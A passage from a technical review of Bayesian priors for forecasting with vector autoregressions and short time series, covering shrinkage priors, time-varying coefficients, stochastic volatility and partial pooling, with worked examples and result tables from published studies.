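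The software package also offers several relatives of the horseshoe. The Dirichlet-Laplace prior gives the coefficients local scales that sum to a fixed total, and the R2D2 prior starts from the share of variance that the regressors explain and divides it among them. Stochastic search variable selection draws each coefficient from either a narrow distribution around zero or a wide one. The guide also describes a compromise with the Minnesota prior, in which each lag has one overall scale for the effects of a series' own past values and another for the effects of other series. A model with four lags then has eight overall scales, plus a local scale for each coefficient.

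### Sparse or dense

Whether the horseshoe should forecast better depends on whether a few coefficients matter a lot (a sparse model) or many matter a little (a dense one). For example, an equation might have 80 independent regressors, 100 observations, a shock variance of 1 and true coefficients whose squares sum to 0.2. In the dense case all 80 coefficients have a size of 0.05, while in the sparse case two have a size of 0.32 and the rest are zero.

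The normal prior with standard deviation 0.05 adds about 0.16 to the squared forecast error in both cases. In the sparse case, knowing which two coefficients matter would reduce this added error to 0.02. In the dense case, keeping just two coefficients would raise it to 0.22. With the horseshoe prior, the large coefficients have to be identified from the data, so the added error in the sparse case cannot fall all the way to 0.02.

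Macroeconomic series largely measure the same booms and recessions, which gives some reason to expect many small coefficients rather than a few large ones. Hiraki and colleagues found that three factors accounted for more than 70% of the variation in their 20 American series. If, for simplicity, one common factor explained 70% of each series, a single series would capture 70% of the factor's variance, the average of five would capture 92% and the average of 20 would capture 98%. A prior that spreads small weights over many series averages away their individual noise, while one that selects only a few keeps more of it. This may also explain why very large models add little, since the average of 131 series would capture 99.7%.

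Studies disagree about which prior forecasts best. In a 2020 study by Cross and colleagues, a Minnesota prior that learns two tightness values forecast better than the horseshoe and the Dirichlet-Laplace, and Hiraki and colleagues cite this result to justify using that prior. Katz and Weiss found the horseshoe best on Canadian data, but the normal prior in their comparison was very loose and was not a Minnesota prior. Heaps and colleagues improved their forecasts of American data by allowing coefficients to be exactly zero. Much of the disagreement seems to come from how well each study tuned the dense prior in its comparison, and a horseshoe forecasting better than a loose normal prior is not evidence that only a few coefficients matter.

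### The forecasting record up to 2003

In the first large test, Doan and colleagues forecast ten American monthly series from 1951 to 1980, including output, prices, money, interest rates and stock prices. The Bayesian VAR's errors, by a measure that combines all ten series, were about 2% smaller one month ahead and 12% smaller a year ahead than those of a separate six-lag autoregression for each series.

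In forecasts a year ahead, the typical error fell by 22% for the price level and 8% for output, but rose by 1% for stock prices and 2% for the money supply. Of all the series, the three economists were most confident that stock prices followed a random walk, and they had given stock prices an especially tight prior.

By the same combined measure, the VAR's improvement over the separate autoregressions a year ahead fell from about 23% in the first decade to 10% in the second. In the third, roughly the 1970s, the VAR was about 2% worse. The autoregressions had the least data behind them in the first decade, so part of the early gain may have come from estimating them badly. Doan and colleagues had chosen the prior's settings on the same thirty years of forecasts, but the results were not sensitive to the prior's tightness, which suggests that this inflated the gains only a little.

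Litterman (1985), in *Forecasting With Bayesian Vector Autoregressions: Five Years of Experience*, reviewed how the method had performed in use. According to Bańbura and colleagues, he found that shrinkage could improve forecasts in a VAR with as few as six variables. Todd judged that the models' unadjusted forecasts seemed as accurate as the hand-adjusted forecasts of other common models. This mattered because a forecaster can repeat a mechanical forecast, test it on past data and use it to estimate the probability of other outcomes, none of which is easy with a forecast based on judgement.

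Bańbura and colleagues provided the evidence for large models. They forecast American employment, consumer prices and the federal funds rate (the central bank's main interest rate) from 1971 to 2003, estimating each model with 13 lags on the latest ten years of monthly data before each forecast. The table gives each model's mean squared error divided by that of a random walk with drift, so a value below 1 means the model was more accurate than the random walk. The three-variable model has a flat prior, and the last column adds the prior on sums of coefficients.

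| Series and horizon | 3 series | 7 series | 20 series | 131 series | 131 series, with sums prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employment, 1 month | 1.14 | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.46 | 0.44 |
| Prices, 1 month | 0.89 | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| Interest rate, 1 month | 1.86 | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Employment, 12 months | 1.02 | 1.21 | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.50 |
| Prices, 12 months | 0.83 | 0.57 | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.40 |
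| Interest rate, 12 months | 2.59 | 1.71 | 1.48 | 1.93 | 0.92 |

The largest model has 1,704 coefficients in each equation and only 120 months of data, yet its forecasts were the best or nearly the best in almost every row. A model with 20 series already achieved most of the gain, as expected from the averaging argument. The prior on sums of coefficients helped little one month ahead but a great deal a year ahead, when it halved the relative error for the interest rate. Without it, the largest model's estimated responses to a change in interest rates eventually exploded.

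The first column exaggerates what the extra series contributed, because the small model has 40 coefficients per equation, too many for ten years of data. When Bańbura and colleagues used a standard criterion to choose fewer lags, the small model's relative errors one month ahead fell from 1.14 to 0.73 for employment, from 0.89 to 0.55 for prices and from 1.86 to 0.99 for the interest rate. Compared with this shorter-lag model, the 131-variable model still cut the squared error by more than a third for employment, but by only 9% for prices.

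With seven series and 13 lags, least squares had squared errors one month ahead between 5.6 and 7.6 times those of the random walk. Leeb's formula gives a factor between 4 and 8 for the 92 coefficients in each equation, depending on whether the first 13 months are used only as lags. Twelve months ahead, the squared error of least squares for the interest rate was 47 times that of the random walk.

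The main alternative to a large VAR is a small VAR with a few added factors, each summarizing the common movement of many series. One month ahead, a version with three factors and few lags had relative errors of 0.52 for both employment and prices and 0.97 for the interest rate. The large Bayesian VAR did slightly better for employment and prices and clearly better for the interest rate.

Aptech's *Replication*, in the documentation of a statistics program, repeats the exercise on American data up to January 2026. Accuracy did not fall as the model grew from 3 to 68 variables, as long as the Minnesota prior shrank the coefficients enough. This is weaker than the original claim that extra series helped.

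### More recent comparisons

Giannone and colleagues tested their long-run prior in VARs with three and seven series. It forecast substantially better than Bayesian VARs with more traditional priors, mainly at long horizons, where predicting a spurious path from the starting values harms forecasts. The theory behind the prior describes output, consumption, investment, wages, inflation and interest rates well, but it is less useful for series whose long-run behaviour economists don't agree on.

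Forecasts can be accurate on average and still misstate their uncertainty. Grob, Daniele and Ziegel (2026), in *Sequentially valid inference for probabilistic inflation forecasts*, checked the stated uncertainty of monthly inflation forecasts for the United States, the euro area and Switzerland, one to twelve months ahead. For each forecast, they calculated the probability it had assigned to values below the actual outcome. These probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1 if the forecasts are calibrated, but cluster near 0 and 1 if the forecasts are overconfident.

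The test works like a series of bets against calibration. The bettor starts with one unit of money and cannot expect to gain if the forecasts are calibrated. For forecasts one month ahead, a fortune of 20 units is evidence against calibration at the 5% level, however often the analyst checks. A test of the whole sample can miss a period when forecasts are too low followed by one when they are too high, because the errors cancel.

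The Bayesian VARs tended to be overconfident. They failed most clearly in the global financial crisis for the United States and in the post-pandemic inflation surge for the euro area. Simple autoregressions and no-change forecasts generally passed. So a large model with a good prior can give accurate point forecasts but intervals that are too narrow when the economy shifts, as happened with the Spanish and British intervals in 2009.

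One response is to let the size of the shocks vary over time and affect the level of the series as well as its spread. Hiraki and colleagues did this for 20 quarterly series from 1960 to 2024, keeping the Minnesota prior. During the 2008 crisis, their model gave better forecasts for more of the variables than a VAR whose volatility affects only the spread of the forecasts. During the pandemic, a simpler version without dynamics in the common factors did better than that VAR.

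### When the links between series are known

All the priors so far start with a coefficient for every pair of series and then shrink those coefficients. Sometimes the forecaster knows which series are connected, for example because they come from neighbouring weather stations or from countries that trade with each other. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Bayesian Generalized Network Autoregressive Model with Structured Shrinkage and Persistence Priors*, use these connections to remove most of the coefficients before applying shrinkage.

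In this network model, each series depends on its own past and on the average past value of its neighbours, with further terms for more distant neighbours. The neighbour coefficients are the same for every series. With 50 stations, five lags and neighbours up to three steps away, the model has 250 own-lag coefficients and 15 network coefficients, compared with 12,500 coefficients in an ordinary VAR with five lags.

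The prior then extends the Minnesota pattern from lag to distance, so the variance of a network coefficient falls with both the lag and the distance on the map. If both declines follow an inverse-square rule, the prior standard deviation for stations three steps away at lag 2 is a sixth of that for immediate neighbours at lag 1. The own-lag coefficients are partially pooled, so each station's coefficient is pulled towards a value common to all the stations at that lag. Kim and Kim also adapted the priors on sums of coefficients and on initial levels, and they estimate the tightness of all these priors from the data.

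They simulated 20 connected series, fitted the models to between 20 and 160 dates, and forecast the next five. The table shows results for networks with random links, one of the three kinds they simulated. The other two gave nearly the same figures. "Network, no prior" is the same type of model fitted without a prior, with its lags chosen by a criterion. Coverage is for 95% intervals.

| Dates | RMSE, network with prior | RMSE, network, no prior | RMSE, Minnesota VAR | Coverage, network with prior | Coverage, Minnesota VAR |
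|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.392 | 0.395 | 0.634 | 93.8% | 98.9% |
| 40 | 0.380 | 0.378 | 0.499 | 94.0% | 97.3% |
| 80 | 0.370 | 0.369 | 0.423 | 94.4% | 87.1% |
| 160 | 0.367 | 0.366 | 0.388 | 94.7% | 73.9% |

The map cut the error by 38% compared with the Minnesota VAR with 20 dates, and by 5% with 160 dates. Once the map had reduced the model to a few coefficients, the prior made almost no difference to the point forecasts, although it allowed Kim and Kim to fit one large model at every series length without choosing the lags.

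The comparison favours the network models, because a network model generated the data. With 160 dates, the Minnesota VAR's 95% intervals had an average width of 0.90, although the shocks alone, with a standard deviation of 0.32, require a width of 1.24. The software must have underestimated the size of the shocks, so the poor coverage is evidence about that program's settings more than about Minnesota priors in general.

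Real wind speeds at 50 stations in England and Wales gave a fairer test, with 240 observations for estimation and 15 starting points for the forecasts. The RMSE was 0.477 for the network model with the prior, 0.490 without it and 0.541 for the Minnesota VAR. About four fifths of the reduction in RMSE relative to the VAR came from the map and one fifth from the prior, but 15 starting points are too few to be sure that the prior helped. The 95% intervals from the network model with the prior contained 92.6% of the outcomes, against 87.2% for the VAR.

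Using a map to decide which coefficients to include is also more restrictive than using a Minnesota prior, as is leaving out a lag. If two distant stations share a wind pattern that the map omits, the model has no coefficient for the direct effect of one on the other.

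## Coefficients that change over time

The priors so far, from the Minnesota prior to the map of weather stations, describe coefficients that stay constant over time. Economic relationships may change. If a central bank changes how it responds to inflation, a single set of coefficients fitted to sixty years of data averages over the different policies.

A model can instead let every coefficient follow a random walk, taking a random step each quarter. A VAR of three series with two lags has 21 coefficients, so over 200 quarters there are 4,200 unknown values to estimate from only 600 observed numbers. As with drifting variances, estimation is possible only because the model ties each value to the one before. The random walk is a prior, and the variance of its steps determines how tight it is.

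### How the size of the steps sets the length of the sample

One coefficient is enough to show the effect:

y(t) = β(t)·x(t) + error(t),  β(t) = β(t−1) + step(t)

Suppose the errors have variance 1 and x(t) is always 1 or −1, so that every observation is equally informative. The Kalman filter then updates the estimate of β as follows, where w is the variance of the steps:

1. Let C be the variance of the coefficient given the data so far. The coefficient then takes a step, which raises the variance to C + w.
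2. The new observation gives its own estimate of the coefficient, y/x, with variance 1. The filter moves the old estimate towards it by a fraction K = (C + w)/(C + w + 1).
3. The variance after the update equals K, and this becomes the new C.

If w is zero, K falls to 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, and the estimate is a plain average of the whole history. Otherwise K settles at a fixed value, and an observation j periods old has weight K(1 − K)^j. The table shows how many observations of a constant coefficient would give an equally precise estimate.

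| Standard deviation of the steps | Weights halve every | Equivalent observations, series of 40 | Equivalent observations, series of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | never | 40 | 200 |
| 0.01 | 69 periods | 38 | 97 |
| 0.05 | 14 periods | 19.8 | 20.5 |
| 0.1 | 7 periods | 10.5 | 10.5 |
| 0.5 | 1.4 periods | 2.6 | 2.6 |

With steps of 0.1, the forecaster effectively has ten observations, and collecting 160 more would not help. Assuming steps that are too small or too large increases the error. If the true steps are 0.1 and the forecaster assumes a constant coefficient, the expected squared error of the latest coefficient is 0.15 with 40 observations and 0.67 with 200, compared with 0.095 for the correct filter. The error is larger with the longer series because more of it is out of date. If the coefficient is constant and the forecaster assumes steps of 0.1, the expected squared error is 0.05,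 compared with 0.025 for a plain average of 40 observations and 0.005 for a plain average of 200.

If x is always 1, this model is simple exponential smoothing, and K is the smoothing weight that Montero-Manso and Scharth found hard to estimate from 16 observations.

### Why the prior decides in a short series

Most of the evidence about slow drift comes from comparing early data with late data. With 40 observations, the difference between the estimates from the two halves has a variance of 0.10 if the coefficient is constant, 0.13 if it drifts in steps with a standard deviation of 0.05, and 0.23 if that standard deviation is 0.1. The forecaster has only one such difference from which to tell these cases apart. Comparing quarters of the sample adds little, because over ten periods the noise is much larger than the drift.

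Suppose the data point to a coefficient of 0.2 throughout the first half and 0.6 throughout the second. Based on this difference of 0.4, the likelihoods of the three step sizes are within 6% of one another, so the data hardly affect the choice among them. But the three step sizes give estimates of 0.40, 0.47 and 0.55 for the current coefficient. A forecaster who thinks the three equally probable beforehand estimates 0.47, while one who gives 80% to a constant coefficient and 10% to each of the others estimates 0.42.

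Maximum likelihood does not avoid the problem. In this example it estimates w as zero whenever the difference between the halves is smaller than noise alone would typically produce. When the true steps are 0.1, that happens in about half of all samples. Stock and Watson, in *Median Unbiased Estimation of Coefficient Variance in a Time-Varying Parameter Model*, showed that the maximum likelihood estimate has a large probability of being exactly zero, which economists call the pile-up problem. They developed estimators that are as likely to be too high as too low. For American output per person since the war, maximum likelihood implied that trend growth had never changed, while the higher estimates from their methods allowed for change.

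Correcting for the pile-up can also go wrong. A well-known model of the natural rate of interest, the rate that neither stimulates nor slows the economy, uses Stock and Watson's method to set the size of one unobserved trend's steps. *Econometric issues with Laubach and Williams estimates of the natural rate* reports that the model applied the method incorrectly and overestimated the steps, even in simulated data where the true steps were zero. The corrected estimate was much smaller and statistically insignificant, and the trend's downward movement depends on the estimated step size.

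Most Bayesian models give w an inverse-gamma prior or its matrix version, the inverse-Wishart. This has the same effect as having already observed some steps of a chosen average size. Feldkircher, Huber and Kastner (2017), in *Sophisticated and small versus simple and sizeable*, explain that such a prior always produces some drift, because it gives almost no probability to variances near zero. If the prior counts as 40 observed steps and the series has 72 periods, the estimated variance cannot fall much below 40/112, or 36%, of the prior's value, even if the coefficient has never moved.

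Whether this matters depends on the size of the steps. Amir-Ahmadi, Mlikota and Stevanović (2025), in *Origins and Nature of Macroeconomic Instability in Vector Autoregressions*, describe a common choice, due to Primiceri, that makes a typical step about 1% of the coefficient's standard error in a training sample of some 40 quarters. In the one-coefficient example this is a step of 0.0016. The coefficient would move by about 0.02 over 200 quarters, so the prior keeps it nearly constant unless the data strongly contradict this. Amir-Ahmadi, Matthes and Wang (2018), in *Choosing Prior Hyperparameters*, warn that such settings have a sizeable influence at the usual sample sizes, and estimate them together with the other parameters. In a model with many coefficients, this allows a common step size to be estimated from the data, as a common tightness can be, but it does little for a single short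 series.

### Priors that can switch the drift off

A small change in notation lets the prior include the case of no drift. Write the coefficient as a starting value plus a scaled random walk:

β(t) = β(0) + s·z(t)

Here z(t) is a random walk whose steps have variance 1, and s is the standard deviation of the coefficient's own steps. Substituting β(0) + s·z(t) for the coefficient in the equation for y gives a regression on x(t) and z(t)·x(t), with coefficients β(0) and s. The sampler draws the path of z as a block and then treats s like any other regression coefficient. A prior centred on zero can shrink s towards zero, the value at which the coefficient is constant.

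Feldkircher and colleagues put two global-local priors, the normal-gamma and a version of the Dirichlet-Laplace, on both β(0) and s. Each prior has an additional tightness value for every lag, so the model tends to shrink distant lags and their drift together. In their 15-variable models, the coefficients that moved most were in the equations for financial series such as exchange rates and share prices.

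Shrinkage leaves many coefficients close to but not exactly zero, and their remaining uncertainty adds up. *Inducing sparsity and shrinkage in time-varying parameter models* (Huber, Koop and Onorante, 2019) therefore adds a second stage that sets small values of β(0) and s to exactly zero in each posterior draw. A coefficient may drift in some draws, stay constant in others and be zero in the rest, so the forecast averages over many simpler models.

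They tested this on simulated regressions with 5, 15 or 30 regressors and 250 or 400 observations. The second stage reduced the average error in the coefficients for every prior when 90% of the true values were zero, but made little difference when only 30% were.

The longer series helped surprisingly little. With a loose prior and few true zeros, going from 250 to 400 observations cut the average error by 5% with five regressors, 15% with 15 and 11% with 30, compared with the roughly 21% we would expect if the coefficients were constant. Huber and colleagues point out that the number of unknown values in these models grows with the sample. The simulated steps in the coefficients were also typically about as large as the errors in y, so only the last few observations were very informative about the current coefficients.

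### Calm periods and sudden jumps

A random walk with a fixed step variance suits gradual change better than jumps. If a coefficient has been constant for years and suddenly rises by 0.6, a filter built for steps of 0.1 captures 39% of the change in five periods. A filter built for steps of 0.5 captures 92%, but in the years before the jump its errors in estimating the coefficient add 24% to the squared forecast error, compared with 5% for the slower filter.

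Dynamic shrinkage lets the step variance itself change. Cho, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *dsp*, a guide to a software package, give the formulas. The step at time t is normal with mean zero and variance exp(v(t)), where

v(t) = m + φ·(v(t−1) − m) + η(t)

The number m sets the usual size of the steps, and φ makes calm and turbulent periods persist. The package's prior for φ has a mean of about 0.67. The shocks η have the heavy-tailed distribution behind the horseshoe, and if φ is zero the model reduces to an ordinary horseshoe prior on the steps. In that case, if the typical step has a standard deviation of 0.01, about 6% of steps have a standard deviation above 0.1. The coefficient can therefore stay nearly constant for decades and then jump.

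A single surprising observation may be an outlier rather than a jump, and it takes a few more observations to distinguish the two. For detecting changes in a series' average, the package adds a separate term for outliers. The horseshoe's tails are so heavy that the next step has no finite mean or variance, so forecasters should report the median and intervals of the simulated forecasts, not the mean.

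### Discounting old data

Discounting replaces the step variance with one number, the forgetting factor λ. Each period, the filter divides the variance of the coefficients by λ instead of adding w to it. In the one-coefficient example, an observation that is j periods old then has a weight proportional to λ^j. A series of 40 observations counts as 33 equally weighted observations if λ is 0.99 and 17 if it is 0.95. *Time-Varying Recalibration of Forecast Distributions* (2026) notes that setting λ to 1 gives an ordinary VAR with constant coefficients, whose estimates the forecaster updates as data arrive.

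The method is fast because fixing λ removes the need to simulate paths of the coefficients. But choosing λ from a short series is as hard as choosing w, and for the same reason. A single λ also discounts old evidence about every coefficient at the same rate. If interest rates stay at zero for seven years, the data from those years contain no information about the effect of changing them. With quarterly data and λ = 0.95, the variance of the interest-rate coefficient still grows more than fourfold, because the filter keeps discarding old evidence and receives none to replace it. A rolling window, such as the ten years that Bańbura and colleagues used, is a cruder version of the same idea that gives full weight to data inside the window and none to data outside it.

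### Changing the error variances alone

A forecaster can also keep the coefficients constant and let only the size of the shocks change. In the usual version, called stochastic volatility, the logarithm of each error variance follows its own AR(1) process. For three series over 200 quarters, this adds 600 unknown values, or 1,200 if the covariances also vary, compared with 4,200 when the coefficients change.

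Letting variances change can also prevent false signs of drift in the coefficients. Suppose that in five of 40 periods the shocks have a standard deviation of 3 instead of 1. An estimate of the coefficient from those five periods alone has a standard error of 1.3. A model with one constant variance would put that error at about 0.6, so it would tend to attribute the extra movement to a change in the coefficient. A model with changing variances gives each of the five observations a ninth of the usual weight. Amir-Ahmadi and colleagues credit Cogley, Sargent and Primiceri with showing that ignoring changes in volatility can produce spurious drift.

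A fair test of drifting coefficients should therefore compare them with a model that has constant coefficients and changing variances, rather than one in which both are fixed.

### Small and large models

Feldkircher and colleagues made that comparison for the euro area, the United Kingdom and the United States, using models of 3, 7 and 15 variables with two lags. They forecast 80 quarters, from the mid-1990s to the mid-2010s, re-estimating the models as data arrived, and used the log score to evaluate the joint forecast of output growth, inflation and the short-term interest rate. They compared models with drifting coefficients under three priors (normal-gamma, Dirichlet-Laplace and a loose one) with a model that had constant coefficients and changing variances.

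One quarter ahead, the results depended on the size of the model:

- With three variables, drift with the Dirichlet-Laplace prior was best in all three economies. For the euro area, even the loose drifting model beat constant coefficients.
- With seven variables, drift with the normal-gamma prior was best. Constant coefficients came last for the United States but did better elsewhere.
- With 15 variables, the normal-gamma prior was still best, but constant coefficients came close, except for the United States.

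Much of the gain in the small models came from the financial crisis of 2008 and 2009, when all the forecasts got worse but those of the Dirichlet-Laplace model worsened least. Four quarters ahead, the shrinkage priors did clearly better than the loose prior with 15 variables, but no better with three or seven. The published version, by Feldkircher, Gruber and colleagues (2024), keeps the main conclusion that drifting coefficients matter in small data sets, while simpler models tend to do better in large ones.

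Leaving out a variable can make a constant relationship look unstable. Suppose growth depends on its own past with a coefficient of 0.3 and on credit conditions with a coefficient of 0.5. If credit conditions used to move by 0.2 for each point of past growth and now move by 0.8, the estimated coefficient on past growth will rise from 0.4 to 0.7 in a model without credit. Adding credit to the model removes this drift.

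Second, errors from drift add up across coefficients. With steps of 0.02, each coefficient adds about 2% to the squared forecast error, however long the series is. An equation in a three-variable VAR with two lags has seven coefficients, which together add about 14%. With 15 variables, it has 31, which add about 63%. The larger model needs a prior that removes most of the drift.

Huber and colleagues' forecasts of American data from 1997 to 2017 show the second effect. The table gives the one-quarter-ahead RMSE of models with drifting coefficients and a horseshoe prior, divided by the RMSE of a large VAR with constant coefficients and changing variances.

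| Variables | Growth, horseshoe | Growth, small values set to zero | Interest rate, horseshoe | Interest rate, small values set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| 8 | 0.62 | 0.49 | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| 20 | 0.82 | 0.53 | 1.06 | 0.89 |

With shrinkage alone, the growth forecasts got steadily worse as the model got larger. Setting small values to zero prevented nearly all of this. Under the Bayesian lasso, the 20-variable model's interest-rate error was 66% above the benchmark's. The benchmark forecast growth poorly, with errors about twice those of the three-variable models, so ratios to the benchmark's error are more useful for comparing the drifting models with one another than for measuring the value of drift. In the largest models, drifting coefficients did not consistently give better log scores than constant ones.

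### How certain the gains are

Pohle, Zahn and Lerch (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification in Forecast Comparisons*, calculated how much of such a gain could be luck. They used the three-variable VAR with 21 coefficients to forecast 116 quarters, from 1991 to 2019. Each forecast used the latest 120 quarters, 48 to set the prior and 72 for the main estimation. With drift, this meant estimating 1,512 coefficient values from 216 observed numbers. The table shows the percentage reduction in the average score compared with the same model without drift, with 90% confidence bands in brackets. The bands allow for the several horizons or variables examined together.

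| Forecast | Point forecast (squared error) | Whole distribution |
|---|---|---|
| All variables, 1 to 8 quarters ahead | 1.8% (−14.4 to 18) | 6.2% (−2.3 to 14.7) |
| All variables, 1 quarter ahead | 13.4% (0.3 to 26.5) | about 15% (5.6 to 23.8) |
| Interest rate, 1 quarter ahead | 32.2% (11.1 to 53.2) | 33.2% (16.3 to 50.2) |
| Output growth, 1 quarter ahead | 5.4% (−12 to 22.7) | 4.9% (−3.9 to 13.7) |

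Only the short-horizon gains are clearly different from zero, and the interest rate accounts for much of them. Even with 116 quarters of forecasts, the data are consistent with drift having made the average point forecast anywhere from 14% worse to 18% better. Pohle and colleagues' comparison model also had constant error variances, so some or all of the gain could come from changing variances. The gain was larger for forecasts of the whole distribution than for point forecasts, as one would expect if the variances mattered.

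### Letting the coefficients move together

The standard model assumes that each coefficient drifts independently, although the coefficients probably change for shared reasons. Amir-Ahmadi and colleagues derive a shared cause for a broad class of economic models. If the economy's true equations are non-linear, the coefficients of a linear VAR fitted to it will drift, and the same few shocks will drive them all. The drift therefore need not mean that policy or behaviour has changed.

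They first estimated a VAR with independent random walks, then summarized the estimated paths by a few common factors. Two or three factors were enough for the coefficients in their five-variable model. In a four-variable model with five lags, the factors replaced 94 separate random walks. Here, dependence between parameters adds information.

The test compared the factor models with the standard drifting model on forecasts of American data from 1980 to 2013. With five lags, the factor models forecast inflation significantly better at every horizon, and the gain grew with the horizon. Their interest-rate forecasts were worse, though not significantly, and their forecasts of output and credit spreads were about as accurate as the standard model's. Their 68% intervals for output were up to 20% shorter. Coverage was close to 68% for most variables, but too high for output and inflation a year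 or more ahead. Outcomes outside the intervals still came in clusters, especially for the interest rate.

The standard model's forecast distributions became too wide at long horizons, and the random walks in its coefficients would explain this. If an autoregressive coefficient is 0.8 now and takes random steps with a standard deviation of 0.05 each quarter, it has a 16% chance of being above 1 after 16 quarters. Simulated paths start to explode when the coefficient is above 1.

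*Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) describes another alternative, in which observed variables such as credit conditions or oil prices determine how the coefficients move. This can explain why the coefficients change, but the forecaster must then estimate how each variable affects each coefficient.

### Few variables is not the same as few observations

"Small" in these studies means few variables, and the series were fairly long. Feldkircher and colleagues' first forecasts for the euro area used about 35 quarters of data, but by the crisis, when drift helped most, the model had nearly 90. The first British forecasts used about 59 quarters and the first American ones 147. The United States was also the only economy where drifting coefficients clearly beat constant ones at all three model sizes. That fits the idea that drift needs data as well as a small model, but the economies also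 differ in other ways. None of these studies shortened the same series step by step to see when drift stops improving forecasts, so they don't show whether it would help with 24 months of sales.

The calculation with 40 observations suggests that a short series cannot show whether its coefficients drift, even when the drift is large enough to make most of the data obsolete. A forecaster who knows that similar products or countries changed gradually could use their histories to choose the size of the steps. Without such information, a prior that strongly favours constant coefficients limits the damage from allowing for drift when there is none, but it makes forecasts slow to adapt if the relationship has changed.

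## Learning the prior from other series

Other series can supply both the centre of a prior and its width. Twenty-four months of sales from one shop provide almost no evidence about how tight the prior for that shop should be, but the same 24 months from each of 30 similar shops provide a good deal, because they show how much the shops differ.

### Partial pooling

Suppose each shop's sales follow an AR(1) with its own φ. Partial pooling assumes that the 30 values of φ come from a common distribution, such as a normal distribution with mean m and variance τ², and estimates m and τ² from all the shops together. The common distribution then acts as the prior for each shop. A rough version of the calculation takes three steps:

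1. Fit an AR(1) to each shop separately. If the 30 estimates average 0.5, then m is about 0.5.
2. Suppose the variance of the 30 estimates is 0.05. With 24 months per shop, sampling error alone would produce a variance of (1 − 0.5²)/24, or 0.031.
3. The remaining 0.019 is an estimate of τ², the variance of the true values.

The usual precision weighting gives a prior this wide the same weight as 40 months of data, so the estimate from a shop's own T months of sales gets a weight of T/(T + 40). The table shows the result for shops whose own estimate is 0.8.

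| Months of sales | Weight on the shop's own estimate | Pooled estimate of φ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.50 |
| 6 | 13% | 0.54 |
| 24 | 38% | 0.61 |
| 120 | 75% | 0.73 |
| 500 | 93% | 0.78 |

As a shop builds up history, its estimate shifts from depending almost entirely on the group to depending almost entirely on the shop's own data. For a typical shop in the chain, pooling lowers the squared error of a one-month forecast by about 12% with six months of data and 2.5% with 24 months.

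The width of the common distribution is uncertain. The variance of 30 estimates has a standard error of about 26%, so the prior in this example could be worth anywhere from about 24 to 130 months of data. With five shops the standard error is about 71%, and the data are consistent with all the shops having the same φ. A full Bayesian calculation puts priors on m and τ² and averages over their possible values.

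Shared shocks reduce the information further. If the monthly shocks of any two shops have a correlation of 0.5, the errors in their estimates of φ have a correlation of about 0.25. Averaging the estimates from 30 shops then reduces sampling error only as much as averaging 3.6 independent estimates would. The shared part of the errors doesn't add to the spread between shops, so step 3 should subtract only three quarters of the sampling variance. Subtracting all of it makes the prior too tight.

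### Pooling and the downward bias

Averaging separate least-squares estimates of φ doesn't remove their downward bias, because they all share it. If the estimates average 0.5 across shops with 24 months of data each, the true average is probably about 0.62. Fitting all the series in one joint model should do better, because it combines evidence from many series before calculating φ and can pool information about the series' means.

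Krone, Albers and Timmerman (2016), in *Comparison of Estimation Procedures for Multilevel AR(1) Models*, measured the effect on simulated data like those from psychological studies that question people several times a day. Each data set had 10 or 25 people with 10 or 25 observations each. The people's values of φ varied around an average between −0.6 and 0.6, with a standard deviation of 0.25 or 0.40. The study simulated 2,000 data sets for each of the 40 combinations of these settings.

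Joint estimation gave a less biased estimate of the average φ than fitting each person separately, and the difference was larger with 10 observations than with 25. The joint estimates varied more from sample to sample than the separate ones. Adding people improved the joint estimates more than adding the same number of observations per person, but adding people hardly reduced the bias of the separate estimates.

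The study fitted each model by both maximum likelihood and Bayesian simulation, and the results differed very little. Nearly all of the improvement therefore came from pooling, which does not require a Bayesian calculation. The Bayesian version's one advantage was a more accurate significance test when people differed a lot. A test at the 5% level wrongly found a non-zero average φ about 5% of the time with the Bayesian model and 10% of the time with maximum likelihood, which treats the estimated spread between people as if it were exact.

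Krone and colleagues concluded that having more people can make up for having fewer observations of each. When φ varied between people with a standard deviation of 0.25, they considered the bias acceptable with at least 25 people and 10 observations each, or at least 10 people and 25 observations each. With a standard deviation of 0.40, they recommended more than 25 people and more than 25 observations each. These results concern the group's average φ, and the study did not test forecasts for individual people.

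### When the series fall into groups

A common prior is a poor choice if the chain contains two kinds of shop. Suppose φ is 0.2 in half the shops and 0.8 in the other half. The common prior has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.3, although no shop has a φ near 0.5. For a shop with 24 months of data and an estimate of 0.7, this prior lowers the estimate to 0.66. A model with two groups gives the shop a 96% probability of belonging to the high group and raises the estimate to 0.78.

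The forecaster usually doesn't know the groups. Clark and Huber (2026), in *Clustered Local Projections for Short and Ultra-Short Time Series*, estimate them together with the other parameters. They study how prices respond to economic shocks, such as a disruption to oil supply, and do not make forecasts. They use local projections, which run a separate regression for each horizon, such as a regression of prices 12 months ahead on today's shock and some control variables. The regression for horizon h loses h observations, so a short series leaves few observations at long horizons.

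Their prior has three levels:

- Each series' response at a given horizon comes from a normal distribution centred on the mean of its cluster.
- The cluster means come from another normal distribution, centred on a value common to all the series. A series alone in its cluster therefore still gets some information from the rest.
- The model allows up to eight clusters, but its prior favours leaving most of them empty, so the data determine how many it uses.

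A series belongs to the same cluster at every horizon, so its responses at all horizons help determine which cluster that is. If a series is too short to have any data at some horizon, its estimated response there comes entirely from the cluster.

Clark and Huber tested this on 500 simulated panels, each with 80 monthly series in four equal groups. Forty of the series had 500 months of data. The other 40 had 100 to 150 months in one design and 25 to 60 in another. The table gives the average absolute error of the estimated responses, divided by the error from fitting each series separately. Both models in the table pool all the regression coefficients, including those on the control variables.

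| Length of series | Prior | 0–4 months ahead | 5–12 months | 13–24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100–150 months | One common centre | 0.93 | 0.64 | 0.46 |
| 100–150 months | Clusters | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.47 |
| 500 months | One common centre | 1.60 | 1.42 | 1.24 |
| 500 months | Clusters | 1.07 | 1.06 | 1.05 |

Pooling with clusters roughly halved the error on the short series and raised it by 5% to 7% on the long ones. Pooling with one common centre raised the error on the long series by 24% to 60%, and Clark and Huber found visible bias in those estimates.

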